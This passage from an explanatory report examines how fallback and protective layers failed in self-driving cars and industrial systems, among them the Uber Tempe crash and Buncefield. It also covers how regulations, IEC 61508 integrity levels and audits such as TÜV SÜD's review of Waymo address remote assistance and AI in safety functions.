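A fallback can also fail because designers delay it to avoid false alarms. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The crash is one of the completed cases in NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*.

According to the agency's 2019 final report, the software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time it discarded the history it needed to predict her path. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

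Uber had programmed the car to suppress hard braking for one second at that point, so that the system could verify the hazard and the safety driver could take over. Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause needless, violent braking. But the car gave the driver no warning during that second, and she had been looking at her phone. By the end of the delay, the collision was unavoidable, and in that situation the software was designed to sound an alert and slow gradually instead of braking as hard as it could. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

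The car was travelling at about 43 mph and was 23 metres from the pedestrian when it detected the danger. Without the delay, braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have cut the impact speed to about 15 mph, ignoring the time the brakes need to respond. It would also have given her about half a second longer to get out of the way.

The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and kept Volvo's system active during automated driving.

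Waymo's cars had a milder version of the problem on flooded roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, on faster roads, the cars might detect a lane too flooded to cross and slow down but not stop. According to a letter from NHTSA, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026, while it was still developing a permanent fix. These interim measures should help keep cars away from floods in predictable places, but a blocked drain can flood a road that no map marks as risky.

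### Remote driving and a silent backup

Tesla's five reported collisions after a remote operator took control are harder to explain because the published summaries don't give the cause. The operator may have misjudged a gap or seen delayed video, or the car may have responded badly to a correct command. The speed cap probably limited the damage, but it can't prevent low-speed collisions with objects such as fences.

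The explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, on 11 December 2005 shows how a backup can fail long before anyone needs it. No AI was involved, but the depot had the same kind of layered protection as many plants that now use AI. A gauge showed operators how full each tank was. If the level rose too high, an independent switch was supposed to stop the flow of fuel.

That night, the gauge on one tank stuck while petrol was still flowing in. The switch didn't work either, because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the working position. The tank overflowed, and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. British investigators found that the gauge had stuck 14 times in the months before the explosion.

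The gauge and the switch at Buncefield were separate devices, as engineers recommend, but a disabled backup looks the same as a working one until somebody tests it. If a backup develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average and engineers test it once a year, it is out of action about 5% of the time, because each fault goes unnoticed for an average of six months. Monthly tests reduce that to about 0.4%. The test also has to leave the device switched on, which the procedure at Buncefield failed to ensure. A robotaxi's fallback for a lost connection needs the same regular testing.

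### Which layer failed

| Incident | What failed | What worked or limited the harm | Change afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Waymo's software drove on after a correct stop | No collisions reported | Software update |
| Austin school bus, January 2026 | Remote agent's answer, which the car accepted | The car's first decision to stop | NTSB investigation still open |
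| San Francisco power cut | Capacity of remote staff and the hotline | The cars' handling of most dark signals | Cars receive information about power cuts |
| Wuhan | Probably the connection, then a stop in live lanes | Doors opened | Not disclosed |
| Cruise | Fallback chosen after a misclassified crash | The first stop | Cars stay still after such a crash |
| Uber | Delayed braking and an inattentive driver | Nothing in time | Delay removed; Volvo's braking kept on |
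| Flooded roads | Slowing without stopping | Detection of the water | Tighter weather limits and new maps |
| Tesla remote driving | Unclear from published summaries | Speed cap | Not stated |
| Buncefield | Tank gauge and shutdown switch | Nothing in time | Stricter guidance on overfill protection |

The table can't show which layer is least reliable, because incident reports rarely record how often the same layer worked. For example, Waymo has not published how many questions about school buses its agents have answered, and one wrong answer would be much more alarming out of 50 than out of 100,000.

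The number of reported violations also depends on how they are detected. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools recorded six, but Koopman points out that Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on bystanders. The gap may therefore be due more to the cameras than to differences in how the cars drove.

Companies write many of the first accounts of these incidents and can leave out the most important fact. In a 2024 agreement with US prosecutors, Cruise admitted that its report to NHTSA did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Anyone relying on that report would have recorded the collision but not the failed fallback.

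Local News Matters wrote that the San Francisco power cut left more than 1,500 Waymo vehicles inoperable. Waymo's filing listed 1,593 stoppages among 829 vehicles, so the news outlet probably counted some vehicles more than once.

The power cut is also the only one of these cases with an available count of successes. There were more than 7,000 crossings and 1,593 stoppages, or about one stoppage for every four or five crossings. Ordinary traffic caused some of the stoppages, so the ratio overstates how often a dark signal stranded a car. The ratio also doesn't measure how many of the agents' answers were correct.

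## What standards, laws and audits require

Laws, standards and audits are supposed to establish, before anything goes wrong, that a machine can stop safely and that its helpers and protective functions are good enough. Several of the most important laws and standards are not yet in force.

In June 2026, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) announced the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. A UN forum had voted for two texts with largely the same technical content. One of them, Regulation 185, would let countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries concerned six months to object to it. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them object, and otherwise takes effect in late January 2027.

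The other text is a global technical regulation, which countries write into their own rules. The United States takes part in this scheme. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country runs its own process and may decline to adopt the text if it explains why.

| Law or regulation | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN Regulation 185 | Mutually recognised approval of automated driving systems | Not in force; objections possible until late January 2027 |
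| UN global technical regulation | Similar requirements for national rules | Adopted in June 2026; each country decides whether to apply it |
| California's driverless rules | State permits for testing and service | Approved on 28 April 2026 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Authorisation of self-driving vehicles, licensing of operators | Enacted; the government aims to implement it fully in the second half of 2027 |
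| Germany's autonomous-driving law | Driverless vehicles in approved areas | In force since 2021 |
| Germany's remote-driving ordinance | Driving on public roads from elsewhere | In force since 1 December 2025, as a five-year trial |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery, including industrial robots | Applies from 20 January 2027 |

The European Union also has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which are already in force. These rules set the 6 km/h limit on remote requests to move a stopped car.

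### Must the vehicle reach a safe state without help?

The UN rules require a fallback that doesn't depend on a person's response. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, says the rules cover two kinds of automated driving. In the first, a person must be ready to take over on request. If that person doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's version of the minimal risk condition. In the second, the vehicle must operate without relying on such a person at all.

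Where a vehicle has to stop is less settled. Draft guidance on the rules suggested that a vehicle with no fallback user could meet a lower standard. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) asked for a correction so that vehicles with and without a fallback user must both aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules when they leave the conditions they were designed for. SAE has the better argument, because an empty car has no one to move it out of a live lane. But "aim to" still allows a stop in the lane, and GlobalAutoRegs notes that the guidance creates no new obligations.

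The rules also contain few fixed tests. In session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case, and monitoring of vehicles in service. A safety management system is a company's procedures for controlling risk. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The law firm Sidley's note on the January draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), likewise finds no single performance figure that a vehicle must reach.

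This flexibility makes sense for fallback, because a car could pass a stopping test on an empty track and still block a junction during a power cut. But the result depends on which situations the manufacturer thinks to include. A safety case might deal thoroughly with one traffic light losing power but omit a thousand losing power on the same evening. Monitoring in service should expose such a gap, but only after it has caused trouble on the road.

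Germany's 2021 law is more specific about lost connections. A driverless vehicle that loses its radio link must put itself into a minimal risk condition, which the law defines as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. One expert suspects that a lost connection made Baidu's robotaxis stop in live traffic lanes in Wuhan. If so, the design would not meet the German requirement wherever a car could have reached a safer place.

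California's older statute on autonomous vehicles requires a car to be able to come to a complete stop if the technology fails and the operator doesn't take over, but it doesn't specify where. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules in April that add a broader condition. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, an automated driving system qualifies for deployment only if it "does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury".

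The rules don't define "unreasonable risk", which gives the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a lot of discretion. Even so, a manufacturer can't assume that leaving the road always satisfies the rule. Cruise's robotaxi made an injury worse by pulling over after it had already stopped.

Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs* reports that automated vehicles in California may not enter an emergency zone and that any already inside must leave. Even a car that had parked itself at the kerb would break this rule if it stayed there. Its fallback therefore has to leave it able to drive again, or the company has to send someone to move it.

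When a fleet causes problems, California's DMV can limit its size or restrict where, how fast and in what weather it operates. This gives the DMV an option between doing nothing and suspending the permit. For example, it could impose limits near schools like the ones Austin's school district asked Waymo to accept.

Under the UK Act, a self-driving vehicle must be able to travel "autonomously", safely and legally, which means that nobody is watching it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A company therefore can't obtain authorisation for a car that relies on a remote worker to brake in time. The Act does allow slower help, and it requires a car with no responsible person on board to have a licensed operator who detects and deals with problems during the journey.

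The Act requires a car that can hand control to someone inside to deal safely with that person failing to take over. The overall benchmark is to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This doesn't settle how far a damaged car should travel to find a safer place to stop, because careful drivers also stop in their lane when they have no better option.

### Who may help, and how quickly?

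German law sets out the most detailed division of labour between a driverless car and its remote helper, called the technical supervisor. When the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely, propose manoeuvres and send the supervisor the data needed to judge them. The supervisor can approve a manoeuvre, but the car must not carry it out if it would endanger anyone. This restriction, like the companies' assurances to Senator Markey, offers little protection when the car couldn't resolve the question itself.

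Germany's implementing ordinance, as issued in 2022, also required the supervisor to have an engineering degree or a comparable technical qualification. This probably helps a supervisor diagnose a faulty vehicle. It seems less relevant to reading a blurred picture of a school bus's stop arm, and it would make a large pool of helpers expensive.

The separate ordinance of December 2025 covers remote driving. It treats the person at the remote station as the vehicle's driver, with a driver's legal duties, and allows remote driving only in areas the authorities have approved. Approving areas individually is a more sensible way to deal with latency than setting a single national limit, because mobile coverage and traffic speeds vary from place to place.

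California's 2018 rules described a "remote operator" as a suitably licensed person who engages and monitors the vehicle and may also be able to drive it. That description doesn't fit Waymo's remote assistance well, because nobody there monitors a car between requests. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the April update the most significant since driverless permits began. Used Car News reports that the update includes new standards for remote operations personnel, a term broad enough to include people who only advise.

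California's clearest time limit is for emergencies. Under the state law AB 1777, a manufacturer has two minutes after officials send an electronic message to direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area. Other emergency provisions, including a duty to maintain a dedicated emergency line, took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. The line should prevent a repeat of the hotline delays during the San Francisco power cut, provided it has enough staff to answer calls.

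The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. In March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) concluded that companies were deciding for themselves how much latency is dangerous. At that point, Markey had announced but not introduced a bill that would set standards for where remote staff work, their qualifications, latency and what companies must report.

The latency standard is the least promising of these. A one-way cap of 200 ms would rule out Waymo's overseas centres but save only about 0.2 seconds on an answer that takes several seconds. A limit on the age of the image an agent's answer is based on would be more useful, because it would include time spent in the queue and the agent's thinking time. Reporting requirements could be more useful still if they covered error rates.

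NHTSA has begun updating its guidance, which will remain voluntary. GlobalAutoRegs lists "Remote Assistance and Operational Oversight" among the possible chapters. The agency is taking comments until 31 July 2027 and may extend that deadline. It can publish drafts of individual chapters before then.

The UN rules won't fill this gap soon because they define only one remote function, remote termination. A submission summarised by GlobalAutoRegs proposes that a second version of the rules distinguish remote monitoring, assistance and intervention, and includes definitions developed alongside a planned ISO standard, 26361. Without agreed terms, a regulator can't easily tell whether a person who draws a path for a car remotely needs the same licence as one who steers it remotely.

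The main American text on the subject is an industry best practice on remote assistance use cases, published in 2023 by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), a group of companies that works under SAE's umbrella. It covers people who advise a vehicle remotely, not those who drive it. Companies don't have to follow it, but auditors have used it to assess Waymo.

### May an AI model itself be the protective function?

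All the rules above allow AI to choose a robot's movements. It is harder to say whether AI may also perform the protective function that stops the robot from hitting someone, because such a function has to meet a safety integrity level (SIL). IEC 61508, the general standard for protective functions, defines four levels. For a function in frequent or continuous use, level 2 requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and the limit is ten times lower at each higher level.

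To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a function meets level 2, engineers would need about

3 / (0.000001 per hour) = 3,000,000 hours

without a dangerous failure. That is 342 years for one robot or 125 days for 1,000 robots running day and night. Level 3 would take the same 1,000 robots nearly three and a half years.

A large fleet could accumulate the hours for level 2, but those hours would be weaker evidence for a neural network than for a relay. Engineers can estimate how quickly a relay wears out from thousands of identical relays. A network gives the same wrong answer whenever it receives the same image, so its failure rate depends on how often such images occur. Three million hours in bright warehouses are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform in a foundry full of steam. Retraining the network changes its answers, so the count may have to start again. Someone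 also has to notice every dangerous failure, including the times when the network missed a person but the arm happened to be moving the other way.

For conventional protective functions, engineers normally supplement testing with known component failure rates, duplicate channels and a strict process for writing software, in which they can trace each requirement to the code that implements it. Nobody can trace a requirement such as "detect a kneeling person" to particular weights in a neural network. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4.

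The EU Machinery Regulation allows AI in a protective function. However, safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour" need an outside assessment, even if the manufacturer follows every relevant European standard. The same applies to systems of this kind built into a machine.

The regulation also sets requirements for control systems. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must not act outside their defined task and movement space, which favours the separate safety-rated controller that factory robots already have. If software performs a safety function, the manufacturer must make it record data on its safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

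The regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", although the term helps determine which systems must have an outside check. A model that keeps learning while at work in the factory clearly qualifies. Most robot models stop learning before delivery, and a manufacturer could argue that their behaviour no longer evolves. The main difficulty in both cases is that nobody can fully inspect what the network has learned. A narrow reading that covers only models that keep learning would therefore exempt many of the systems that most need an outside check.

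For a robot that runs a vision-language-action model, the simplest course is to keep the model out of the protective function. If a certified laser scanner and a safety controller stop the arm, the model isn't what ensures safety, so this part of the rules doesn't apply to it. The maker still has to assess the rest of the machine, including the harm that a permitted movement can do.

The most direct advice on language models in industrial plants comes from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote with eight partner agencies. It covers AI in the computers that monitor and control physical processes. The agencies conclude that systems such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because AI can be unreliable and can invent plausible but false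 information.

The guidance is less restrictive about other machine learning. It lists small pre-trained models on local controllers as a possible use, for tasks such as maintaining a known safe state. It places language models mainly in business networks, where they work on data exported from the plant. The distinction is reasonable because a small model that takes a few sensor readings is easier to test than one that can produce any sentence. But it is only a rule of thumb, and a small model can also fail on readings unlike those in its training data.

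CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, for safety and latency reasons. Operators should set thresholds at which the plant reverts to non-AI systems, but the guidance leaves the choice of thresholds to them. They should also be able to return any AI-run process to conventional automation or manual control, and should add the new ways AI can fail, and how to bypass it, to their existing safety procedures.

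Some of this advice conflicts. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run the plant by hand. The longer the AI works well, the weaker the manual fallback becomes, unless the operator schedules regular practice without the AI. The agencies also tell operators to compare false alarms with the base rate of real faults, since frequent false alarms tire supervisors.

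The guidance would also discourage some forms of remote control. It favors designs in which a plant sends data out to an AI system without giving that system lasting access to the plant's network. A model that predicts when a pump will need maintenance fits this design well. A cloud model that sends new settings every five minutes, like Google's cooling system, needs a route back into the network. Google's local checks limit what a bad setting can do, but an attacker could still exploit that route.

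The whole document is voluntary, so an operator that let a language model decide when to shut down a reactor would only be ignoring the agencies' advice, though it might well break its industry's separate safety rules.

### What did Waymo's auditors check?

Audits are one way to find out whether a company does what such texts recommend. Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had spent several months auditing its remote assistance and safety case programmes. Waymo says it was the first company in its industry to complete independent audits of both.

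For remote assistance, the auditors examined how Waymo trains its agents and carries out its procedures, and they spent several days watching operations at a site. They concluded that Waymo's policies and practices followed the AVSC best practice on remote assistance use cases.

The safety case audit covered how Waymo makes claims about safety, finds evidence for them and manages the whole argument. The auditors reviewed documents and interviewed staff to check that the company applied its policies consistently. They compared the programme with another AVSC best practice and with ISO 15026-2, an international standard for the structure and contents of such arguments. Organising an argument well makes it easier to challenge but doesn't guarantee that its conclusion is right.

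This is better evidence than the letters to Markey, because outsiders saw the work being done. An auditor can discover that agents skipped their training or don't follow a written procedure. But the announcement is Waymo's own summary, without the audit report, the number of answers the auditors examined, an error rate or a response time. Waymo also doesn't say which site the auditors visited.

The San Francisco power cut and the wrong answer about the Austin school bus both came within three months after the audit, although TÜV SÜD had also evaluated Waymo's first-responder programme earlier. Neither event shows that the auditors made a mistake, because a centre can follow its staffing procedure and still be too small for a citywide emergency, and an agent who has completed every course can still misread a picture.

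A few days of observation would also be unlikely to catch rare errors. If agents give one wrong answer in 1,000 and an auditor watches 500 answers, there is a 61% chance of seeing no errors. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000, the auditor would have to check about 3,000 answers and find every one correct.

Under the earlier assumptions about Waymo's 70 agents, they would give 3,000 answers in somewhere between nine minutes and seven hours. Establishing the right answer to each question would take much longer. An auditor could use what the car recorded after the agent replied, which will sometimes show clearly whether the lane was closed or the bus was still loading.

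A sample of all requests would be mostly easy questions, so an auditor should also sample the dangerous ones separately. If one request in 1,000 concerned a stopped school bus, collecting 3,000 answers to such requests would take between six days and ten months. The auditor could settle for about 300, which is enough to support a claim that the error rate is below 1%.

Staff capacity needs a separate test. An auditor could replay the cars' requests from the San Francisco power cut to the staff on an ordinary night shift, without involving real cars, and measure how long the staff took to get to the last request.
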